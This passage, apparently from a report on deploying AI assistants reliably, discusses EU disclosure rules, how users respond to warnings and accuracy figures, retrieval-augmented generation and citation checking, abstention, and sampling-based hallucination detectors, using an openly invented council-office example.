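- its tested and expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with the accuracy metrics and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect these levels;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where relevant, how the system can help explain its output, how it performs for particular groups, what input data it needs, and how to interpret its output;
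- changes to the system and its performance that the provider planned at the first conformity assessment;
- measures for human oversight;
- computing needs, expected lifetime and maintenance, including software updates;
- where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

The article covers most of what a statement of conditions needs. It includes a duty to name circumstances that affect accuracy, which a provider cannot meet by reporting a single average. But it requires performance by group only "when appropriate", and it sets no minimum number of test questions, so a provider could report "96% accurate" without revealing that the result came from 50 questions.

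The duty also does not apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I (Future of Life Institute, *Article 13*).

Article 13 governs the information a provider gives a deployer but not what the deployer shows users, so information can also be lost between deployer and user. The hypothetical office knows that its assistant gets 34% of questions about individual entitlement wrong and made no errors in 300 questions about opening hours. If its web page carries only the warning "AI can make mistakes", residents won't learn from it that the assistant is much less reliable on entitlement.

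### What users do with warnings and accuracy figures

A warning can fail because users don't doubt the answer, don't check it, or don't let the result change their decision. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish these three steps and found that studies usually measured only the decision. They also found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed.

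The trial reported in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) is less conclusive than its title suggests. In it, 186 medical students diagnosed three cases that each fitted two diagnoses. After a student chose one diagnosis, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Students who saw a prominent warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not. But few students followed the advice even without a warning, so there was little room for a warning to reduce the number of changes, and changing a diagnosis was not necessarily a mistake because the cases were ambiguous. The confidence interval is also wide, ranging from a halving of the odds of a change to more than a doubling.

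A slightly different disclaimer did better on one task. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer questions from the US law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some of them saw the advice with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their problem. The researchers divided the rate at which people followed helpful advice by the rate at which they followed unhelpful advice. The reminder improved this ratio on the law school questions (*p* = 0.04) but not on the beans. Bo and colleagues tested three measures on two tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the improvement may be due to chance. They also expect people to eventually ignore a permanent notice.

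More detailed warnings change people's opinions of language models more clearly than their decisions about using them. Zhou and colleagues showed 384 US adults cards about the risks of language models, each with an example conversation about health, and compared them with 116 people who saw only "AI can make mistakes". Trust in the models for health information was lower with the cards, at 2.73 on a five-point scale compared with 3.13. Cards about health risks lowered trust further than cards about general risks. Confidence in deciding when to use a model did not rise. It was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

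These results come from people who had to spend at least five seconds on each card and rate its importance, which residents visiting a website would not do. The study also measured what people reported, not whether they relied on the right answers. Its cards described kinds of risk but gave no error rates.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring decisions. Its 2,610 participants each discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" reduced trust in it. The banner had no significant effect on how willing participants were to repair the relationship or how right they thought they had been, although the study could not rule out a small effect on the latter. Flattery about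 a quarrel may be harder to discount than a wrong licence fee, which a resident can look up, so the result applies only loosely to factual errors.

A general accuracy figure may also lead people to rely on a system for questions it often gets wrong. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier studies in which information about a system's accuracy increased people's reliance on it. If the office advertised its assistant as 96% accurate, residents might check its answers less often, even on questions about their own entitlement, where a third of the answers are wrong.

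The best evidence for giving accuracy figures by category comes from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who asked 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, and others had help from a simulated AI that they were told was 90% accurate. The AI was right only 20% or 40% of the time on ten of the 30 items, and one group saw that accuracy figure whenever such an item appeared.

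People given these figures did significantly better than people without the AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher on any task than that of people given the AI without the figures. Blanchard and colleagues overstate the study when they describe it as showing improvement across three domains. The clearest benefit was on two similar woodpeckers, where people with the AI alone did worse than people with no AI because they accepted its mistakes. The figures removed this disadvantage. On fake reviews, knowing that the AI was probably wrong did not help people judge the flagged items, perhaps because they could not tell which reviews were fake themselves.

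The study had about 25 people per group and did not involve a language model, so it supports only the modest conclusion that telling people a system's accuracy by category can help those who have a better way to find the answer. Unlike a confidence mark beside a particular answer, these accuracy figures come from earlier tests and are the same for every question in a category. To give residents a better way to find the answer, the office would put the warning about individual entitlement next to the official form. Microsoft cautions that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises testing them with a system's actual users. The office could do this by counting how many residents go on to open the form.

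### Building the conditions into the product

The office can also enforce the conditions itself. It can connect the assistant only to pages on tested subjects, or block a topic so that questions about it get a fixed message. It can also route those questions elsewhere, such as to a calculator that applies the benefit rules directly or to a member of staff.

As early as June 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs jointly recommended that developers name the domains where language models need extra scrutiny, document known weaknesses, and enforce their usage guidelines with measures such as content filters and approval of applications before release. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, takes a similar approach in its standards for AI financial products. It says a product should keep to information relevant to its role, flag answers that may be out of date, and recognise when to pass a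 problem to a person.

Software can help developers and deployers choose controls that suit a system's stated purpose. *Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney and colleagues, 2024) describes an IBM prototype that takes a description of the intended use, such as a medical chatbot that assesses symptoms, and identifies likely risks. It also suggests models and tests, and records the safeguards the system needs before approval. The prototype uses language models to fill in the risk questionnaire and rate severity, so its own output needs checking, and it prompts a person to confirm its suggestions.

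A system can only block a topic if it recognises questions about it. Suppose the office's filter for questions about individual entitlement catches 90% of them. Of the 500 a day, 50 still get through, and the assistant answers about 17 of those wrongly. If the filter also wrongly blocks 2% of the other 9,500 questions, 190 residents a day lose an answer that would usually have been right. Wrong answers fall from 400 to about 242 a day, compared with 230 if the filter were perfect. The filter is worthwhile on these invented figures, but the office must test it together with the assistant to find the real ones. The test should include mixed questions, such as one that asks for a permit fee and whether the resident qualifies for a discount.

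For categories with high error rates, enforcement is a better choice than a warning because it does not depend on residents reading or remembering anything. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the review by Blanchard and colleagues, advising organisations to narrow a chatbot's scope or pause its expansion if they cannot tell whether users check answers, review those answers themselves or refer high-stakes questions to a person. A written statement is still necessary so that staff know which categories to block and residents know where else to go.

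### When the model changes

One objection to stating conditions is that they may soon be out of date. If the developer replaces the model, the 300 error-free answers about opening hours came from a different system. Even if the new version is more accurate on average, it can be better on permits but worse on benefits. The office can cause the same problem by rewriting its guidance pages or changing the assistant's instructions.

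Existing rules deal with this only partly. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commit to keeping their documentation up to date, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, but this documentation does not supply new error rates for the office's categories. Partnership on AI encourages developers to renew their safety processes after a significant update, such as adding video or a live database. A routine new version might not qualify, even if it changes how often the assistant guesses. Article 13 requires the instructions to include changes that the provider planned in advance, but not unplanned ones.

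Cabrera and colleagues suggest issuing new descriptions of a model's behaviour with each update, so that users do not rely on outdated expectations. The office would therefore put the model version and test date on the statement, and retest before switching versions. Grading 1,200 answers at five minutes each takes 100 hours. If the developer withdraws the old version before the office has finished, the safest course is to keep the existing exclusions and let the new version answer only those categories where not knowing the error rate would do little harm.

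## Basing answers on documents and checking them against the source

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can make answers more accurate by giving the model relevant passages from a collection of documents, so that it can read a fact instead of recalling it. Conditions of use only help people decide which answers to rely on. The invented office's guidance pages list the permit fee, so the model doesn't need to have learned it in training.

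### Five steps and their errors

The deployer first chooses the documents, and software cuts them into passages of a few paragraphs. If an obsolete page stays in the collection, the model can repeat it accurately and still be wrong. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports that Microsoft's Copilot claimed in 2025 that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006.

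Search software then ranks the passages. A keyword search looks for words from the question. An embedding search converts the question and each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and looks for the closest matches. Either method can return a passage that resembles the question but concerns something else. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked the legal research tool Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. The tool relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term.

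The system passes only the top few passages to the model, often five. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built a test from a wiki about the video game Minecraft. Their search ranked the passage a question came from in the top five for 91% of 700 answerable questions. The model did not receive that passage for the other 63.

Next, the model writes an answer from the passages, and it can make errors at this step. When Magesh and colleagues tested Westlaw's research tool, one answer stated the opposite of what the US Supreme Court had decided in a case about a fraudulent loan. Another attributed a position to a court, although the passage attributed it to the defendant.

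Finally, the system attaches citations, which may not support the claims beside them. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, neither of the cited sources contained many of the figures in the answer.

The invented office might trace its 400 daily errors to these steps as follows.

| Step | What goes wrong | Wrong answers a day (invented) | Would comparing the answer with its passages reveal the error? |
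|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | A page is out of date | 120 | No |
| Search and selection | The right passage does not reach the model | 100 | Only if the model fills the gap from memory |
| Answer | The model misreads or overstates a passage | 140 | Yes |
| Citation | The linked page does not support the claim | 40 | Yes, if the check uses the linked page |

To find out which step failed, the office has to keep a record of the passages that the model received for each answer.

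### Legal research and news

LexisNexis, the company behind Lexis+ AI, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested such promises in spring 2024 with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions before the test so that they could not select the ones the tools got wrong, and they graded every answer by hand. Another grader independently graded 48 of the answers and gave the same grade 85% of the time. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, so the term covered more than made-up content. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused the question or gave no sources for its main claims.

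The table gives the results for three tools. More than one cause can contribute to a hallucinated answer.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinated, of answers that were not incomplete (calculated) | 21% | 44% | 46% |
| Cause: search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
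| Cause: source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Cause: error of reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI also left most questions without a complete answer. It searched only articles by the company's own lawyers, not cases and statutes. Better search would help Lexis+ AI most, but Westlaw's tool needs a different fix because it often found relevant material and then reasoned wrongly from it.

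All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 working without documents, so the study supports retrieval but contradicts the advertising. Its percentages are out of date because the products and their underlying models have changed. The questions were also deliberately difficult, and Magesh and colleagues did not intend the rates as estimates for lawyers' everyday use.

The researchers also observed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the system added citations after writing the answer and suppressed those to overruled cases. If so, the filter left the error in place and removed the reader's best means of noticing it. Designers of such systems need to remove obsolete documents from the collection before the model can use them.

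In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%.

Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants. The journalists had asked each assistant to use their own organisation's material where possible, and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. Most people don't make this request, so the sourcing figure may be too high for ordinary use. The accuracy figure is less open to this objection, since the rates for all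 four assistants were between 18% and 22%. Performance also improved on the BBC's own questions, where the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months.

### Citations that fail

Some links cited by language models do not open, so readers cannot use them to check the answer. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Between 5% and 18% of each system's addresses did not open. Between 3% and 13% did not open and also had no record in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, which suggests that the system had invented them. The other dead links had once worked, so a fresher search index would help with those but not with the invented ones.

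Rao and colleagues then gave three models a link checker to use while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visits. A smaller model used the checker but kept proposing links the checker had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. The invented office has an easier task because it knows which pages exist. It can allow links only to pages the model has received.

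A working link may still not support the claim. For the *New York Times*, the start-up Oumi analysed 4,326 Google searches to test AI Overviews, the answers that Google displays above its search results. Oumi used one language model to judge whether each answer was correct and another to compare every sentence with the cited pages. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85% to 91% when Google moved to a newer model. But among correct answers, the share that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%. Google objected that the study had "serious holes".

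Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, found similar gaps in other products. They analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and put 1,000 prompts to the same companies' models. They split the answers into claims and compared each claim with the pages the system had found. The citation right after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. Many other claims were supported by another citation in the answer or by a page the system had found but not cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any of the pages.

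A missing source can also be a sign of error. In ChatGPT's answers, claims supported by the citation beside them scored 3.47 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 2.84 for claims without any support.

Research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, often pass notes from one model to another, and citations can be lost each time. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces each sentence in a report back through these notes. It labels claims that the notes don't support separately from claims that they support but whose citations are missing.

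### Checking an answer claim by claim

A deployer can run the same comparison automatically on every answer. The software splits the answer into individual claims, finds the passage relevant to each, and uses a judge model to check whether the passage supports the claim. Suppose a resident asks the invented assistant about parking permits, and it answers: "A permit costs £60 a year. You can apply online. All permits expire on 31 March."

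| Claim | Passage on the office's pages (invented) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A permit costs £60 a year | "The annual fee is £60." | Supported |
| You can apply online | "Apply online or at the counter." | Supported |
| All permits expire on 31 March | "Most permits expire on 31 March. Visitor permits last 90 days." | Not supported |

The claim about expiry fails because the model turned "most" into "all". The system can delete the sentence, rewrite it to match the passage, or hold back the whole answer. Deleting the sentence would leave the resident without a date, so it is better here to rewrite it and check it again.

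Two of the three claims have support, but the answer would still mislead anyone with a visitor permit. Error rates therefore look lower when counted per claim than per answer. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being unsupported, an answer with ten claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. Longer answers may have contributed to Westlaw's poor result, since its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

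The result also depends on the instructions to the judge model. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a way to train research agents, uses an instruction that counts cited text as relevant if it supports some key points of the sentence. By that standard, the passage about permits would pass as a source for the false claim about expiry, because it mentions 31 March. A deployer that wants to catch such errors has to ask the judge model whether the passage supports the whole claim, including words such as "all" and "must".

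A supported claim can still be false if its source is out of date. Suppose the permit fee rose to £66 in April and the office updated one page but forgot another. The claim that a permit costs £60 would pass the check because the forgotten page supports it. Even a perfect source check would miss the 120 of the office's 400 daily errors that come from outdated pages. It would also pass an answer that leaves out a deadline.

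The reliability of judge models depends on how subtle the errors are. In a sample that Amani and colleagues checked by hand, people agreed with the automatic verdicts 93% of the time. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, found much less agreement in a small pilot that included overstated claims. Mohammadi graded 30 parts of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 20 and with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 22. Most of the disputes were about whether an answer had gone slightly beyond its source. On rereading, Mohammadi found mistakes on both sides.

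Changing the judge can change the conclusion. With Haiku as the judge, 25% of Haiku's own answers to parts that the source covered were judged to contain an extra unsupported claim. With Sonnet as the judge, the rate for the same answers was 56%, and Haiku's apparent lead over a small Llama model disappeared. Both judges come from Anthropic, and Mohammadi was the only human grader, so these results don't establish which judge is right.

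Some standard scores also penalise answers that admit to lacking information. RAGAS, a tool for measuring faithfulness to a source, marked down all 20 answers in another of Mohammadi's samples, including five with no unsupported claims. One reason is that it treats "I don't have that information" as a claim the source doesn't support. An office that used this score to choose between systems could end up preferring one that guesses.

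### When the passages do not contain the answer

Sometimes the document collection does not contain the answer. Thakur and colleagues wrote 300 questions about features added to Minecraft after the date of their copy of the wiki. A model should reply that it lacks the information. They tested 27 models, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and let the models use their own knowledge as well as the passages.

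| Average over all models and settings | Correctly admits not knowing (unanswerable questions) | Accuracy (answerable questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17% | 24% |
| One search, five passages | 56% | 69% |
| Up to two more searches if the model asks for them | 46% | 69% |

Retrieval helped with both kinds of question, but the models still answered nearly half the questions they should have declined. Further searching made them less likely to decline such questions and barely improved accuracy. One model correctly declined a question about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube after a single search, but after searching again it answered using a passage about the Magma Cube. Thakur and colleagues caution that their comparison cannot separate the effect of repeated searching from that of having more text. Larger models were more accurate but no more likely to decline when they should,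 and newer models did no better than older ones, so a deployer can't count on the next model to solve the problem.

Many of the failures were denials. Asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, one model replied that it gave none because no such item existed. The item was real but newer than the model's documents. Perplexity made a similar mistake in the news study. It found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. If the invented assistant denies the existence of a benefit introduced last week, an eligible resident may never apply.

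The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to answer only from the reference material and to say when the material does not cover part of a question. Mohammadi tested this on two models, using three-part questions and material that often covered only one or two of the parts. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled 71% of the gaps with claims of its own and Llama 3.1 8B filled 90%. With it, the rates fell to 0% and 6%, or to 2% and 9% when a stricter judge scored the answers. The remaining errors were mostly overstatements, such as answering "no" where the material said that "many job sites prohibit bots".

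This instruction can make models withhold right answers. Llama withheld 7% of the answers that the material contained, and Thakur and colleagues report that another prompt restricting models to the passages made them decline many answerable questions. The problem is worst when search works badly. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a system for research groups, reports that all three models tested scored worse with a fixed set of retrieved abstracts than with no documents. When the right document was not among the top five results, the Qwen models tended to treat the information as unavailable. One of them declined 75% of the questions, compared with 23% when it answered from memory.

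Whether that is a failure depends on the use. A researcher may welcome a recalled answer as a lead, but a resident needs to know the office's actual fee. The office should therefore accept the extra refusals and respond to them by fixing its search.

Telling a model to abstain gives little protection against a misleading passage. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages in which a plausible false answer had replaced the true one. According to Mohammadi, telling the models to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A page with an obsolete fee poses the same difficulty because it looks like a good source.

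Developers can also train models to decline questions they can't answer. Thakur and colleagues tested a small model trained this way. It declined 89% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 36% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. As with training models to abstain when answering from memory, this made the model more cautious without making it much better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

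### What the deployer controls

The office controls the documents more fully than any other part of the system. It can give each page an owner and a review date, keep each fee on a single page, and remove old guidance on the day it changes. It must update the search index at the same time, or the assistant will keep retrieving the old text after the website has changed.

The office can test search separately from the model. Clerks take 300 real enquiries, mark the passage that answers each one, and count how often that passage reaches the model. If the right passage arrives for only 270 of them, a better model cannot reliably answer the other 30. Sending more passages per question might catch some of these, but in the Minecraft test, giving models ten passages instead of five made "I don't know" answers less common. So after any such change, the office should repeat its test with enquiries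 that its pages do not cover.

The developer determines how well the model reads, how readily it fills gaps and, in systems that let the model choose, how often it searches. Instructions can change these behaviours only to a limited extent. Amani and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on the same 1,000 prompts, giving each model its own search instructions and the other's. The older model, o4-mini, searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 with its own instructions and only 169 with those of o4-mini.

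More searching did not always improve answers. On the prompts where GPT-5.3-chat searched, it scored 3.50 out of 5 for factuality with search and 2.81 without. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 825 prompts and scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without (3.41). The office can have the system search its guidance pages for every enquiry instead of leaving the decision to search to the model.

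Deployers that buy a finished product have fewer of these options. A law firm that subscribes to a research tool does not choose the documents or the search method, and may not know when either changes. Magesh and colleagues noticed that the tools' answers changed during their study, but could not tell whether the cause was a new model or the vendor's own engineering.

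## Detecting errors by comparing several answers to the same question

A deployer that has no source to check an answer against can ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of error. This method is called sampling-based detection. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, according to the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words, so their answers can change from one attempt to the next. A model that has learned a fact well will mostly repeat it, even if the wording changes, whereas one that is guessing tends to give different answers, as when a model gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai.

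### From disagreement to a score

The software asks the question *n* times, sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning, scores how widely they spread over the groups, and flags the question if the score exceeds a threshold. It has to compare meanings because "28 days" and "four weeks" are the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in one group if each implies the other, and use a language model to judge whether they do. Their score is

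semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

The sum runs over the groups, and *p* is each group's share of the probability. If the provider hides the model's probabilities, the deployer can instead use each group's share of the sampled answers, which works about as well.

Suppose a resident asks the invented office's assistant how long they have to claim a discount, and the software samples ten answers.

| Meaning | Answers out of ten (invented) | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
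|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 30 days | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 14 days | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |

The score is about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings would score ln 10, or 2.30, and a nine-to-one split would score 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would flag this question. The score does not show which answer is wrong. If the deadline is 28 days and the assistant was about to say so, the flag is a false alarm.

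The method's main weakness is that it cannot detect an error the assistant repeats every time. If the assistant gives last year's licence fee ten times out of ten, there is one group, *p* is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the score is zero. Ten correct answers would also score zero, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

Comparing fewer answers makes it more likely that an error will go undetected because every answer repeats it. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, ten samples will all agree on it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and five samples about 59% of the time.

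### Three early methods and their successors

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced a check that needs only the text of a model's answers. The check takes one main answer and 20 further samples, then asks a language model whether each sample supports each sentence of the main answer. It scores each sentence by averaging the results, counting "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1, so a sentence that 15 of the 20 samples do not support scores 0.75.

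Researchers tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3, most of them about people. Human graders found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Averaged over possible flagging thresholds, 93% of the sentences SelfCheckGPT flagged were wrong, compared with 88% for the best score based on GPT-3's own word probabilities. Random flagging would have reached 73% because errors were so common. When the task was to find seriously wrong sentences in passages that were not entirely made up, SelfCheckGPT reached 53% and random flagging 30%.

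Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised that 53% to 65%, so a deployer with a good source should check answers against it first. A successor, *SelfCheck-Eval*, includes a module that needs less computation. It counts how often each word of the answer appears in the samples, because a name or date that few samples contain may be wrong.

*Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) presents ChatProtect, a tool that looks for direct contradictions between just two versions of a statement at a time. It extracts a fact from each sentence, leaves out the last part, and asks the model to fill the gap. In a description of the computer scientist William T. Freeman, ChatGPT wrote that he was born on 15 August 1955 in the United States. When ChatProtect asked ChatGPT to complete "He was born", it wrote 1960.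 A language model then judged that the two statements conflicted and shortened the original to "William T. Freeman was born in the United States."

A contradiction is stronger evidence of an error than a high entropy score because two contradictory statements cannot both be true. Mündler and colleagues found contradictions for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences in long answers. Their detector's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged contradictions that are real with the share of real ones that it flags, was about 80%. Its corrections removed up to 89.5% of the contradictions, but they may also have deleted some true statements. Both statements were false in 63% of ChatGPT's contradictions, and one was true in the other 37%.

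*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) describes FINCH-ZK, a later system that also corrects the errors it finds. It samples answers from several models and rewords the question to expose errors that a single model would repeat.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of six models and five sets of questions, with ten samples per question. The average AUROC was 0.79, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Treating every wording as a different answer gave 0.69. Grouping can still go wrong, as when a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service and answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The software put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*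 (2025) lists later versions designed to make such decisions less all-or-nothing, for example by measuring how similar two answers are.

Some experts already recommend the method for medicine. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls it "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". Later tests on medical questions were less encouraging.

### Later tests

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tested semantic entropy on small open models. On Llama 3.2 3B, its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.88 on trivia questions but 0.69 on medical questions, which the model got right only 22% of the time. With an AUROC that low, a filter that blocks high-entropy answers would let many wrong answers through or block many right ones.

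*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared detectors, including one that simply checks how many words the samples share, on models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, compared 17 methods on ten models and eight sets of questions. The table shows AUROC scores from the two comparisons. The GPT-4o-mini row averages the published scores for the eight sets.

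| Test | Model | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Does the Ranking Hold?*, trivia | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.84 (shared words) |
| *Does the Ranking Hold?*, trivia | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 (shared words) |
| Villani and colleagues, eight sets | GPT-4o-mini | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.68 (word probabilities from one answer) |

The same method scored 0.88 in one study and 0.69 in another, using the same Llama model and trivia collection. The set-ups must have differed a great deal, since the model answered 64% of the questions correctly in the first study and 6% in the second. The second study had only 12 correct answers out of 200, and the confidence interval for its 0.69 score runs from 0.50 to 0.86. It therefore cannot show which detector is best, but it gives no reason to use the more elaborate ones on short trivia answers.

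GPT-4o-mini's 0.58 is barely better than chance, but the model is an unfavourable case. Across all 80 combinations of model and question set, the simpler method and semantic entropy did not differ significantly. Villani and colleagues used the same answers to set up their method and to test it, and they used a small language model for the grading.

Combining signals may help more than refining one. On its benchmark, *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.60 for semantic entropy alone and 0.82 for the best run of a detector that combines semantic entropy with 30 other measurements, such as whether answers stay the same when the question is reworded.

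### Errors that a model repeats

Detectors without outside knowledge measure a model's confidence or consistency, not whether its answers are true, as *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) points out. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They aim only at arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, and exclude those that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training text contained a common misconception. (Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for errors that persist however one asks.)

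Comparing answers misses errors that the model repeats every time, so its usefulness depends partly on how common those errors are. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on one set of general questions. The paper proposes training the model to vary its answers more when it is unsure, which only someone able to retrain the model can do.

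*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter definition, counting an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's most probable answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. A score below 0.5 means that the wrong answers tended to look more certain than the right ones. This is to be expected, because the researchers selected errors whose samples all agreed, while some right answers vary.

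They also compared models of different sizes, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If this pattern continues, sampling will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

Evidence from stronger models is mixed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers that 53 graduate students had collected from GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall, but its samples agreed less often, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time. In a check with 48 questions and ten samples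 per question, high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These error rates would greatly overstate the errors in an office answering routine enquiries, because the questions were hard and some of the listed answers may be wrong. Multiple choice also inflates agreement. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions, so some of its apparent certainty came from where an option appeared in the list. A deployer can reduce this false agreement by varying the wording of the question between samples.

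In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 of 1,037 practice questions for the US law school admission test. Taking the majority of five answers corrected 18 of these errors without making any right answers wrong. All five answers agreed on 93% of the questions, so a detector that flagged any disagreement would have flagged about 75 questions, including at least 18 of the 28 errors. The paper concludes that the best models repeat their errors, so that sampling more answers does not help, but this fits the roughly ten errors that remained after the vote better than it fits all 28.

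Allowing a model to abstain removes many persistent errors. Kim and colleagues asked two models each question in up to 30 wordings and at several randomness settings. Of the questions that a model first got wrong, it gave confident wrong answers every time on 36%. That share fell to 4% when the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know". Seven detectors that rely on uncertainty missed an average of half the remaining persistent errors, though the rate varied widely between detectors. They were better at flagging answers in which the model had already expressed doubt, but readers can see that doubt without a detector.

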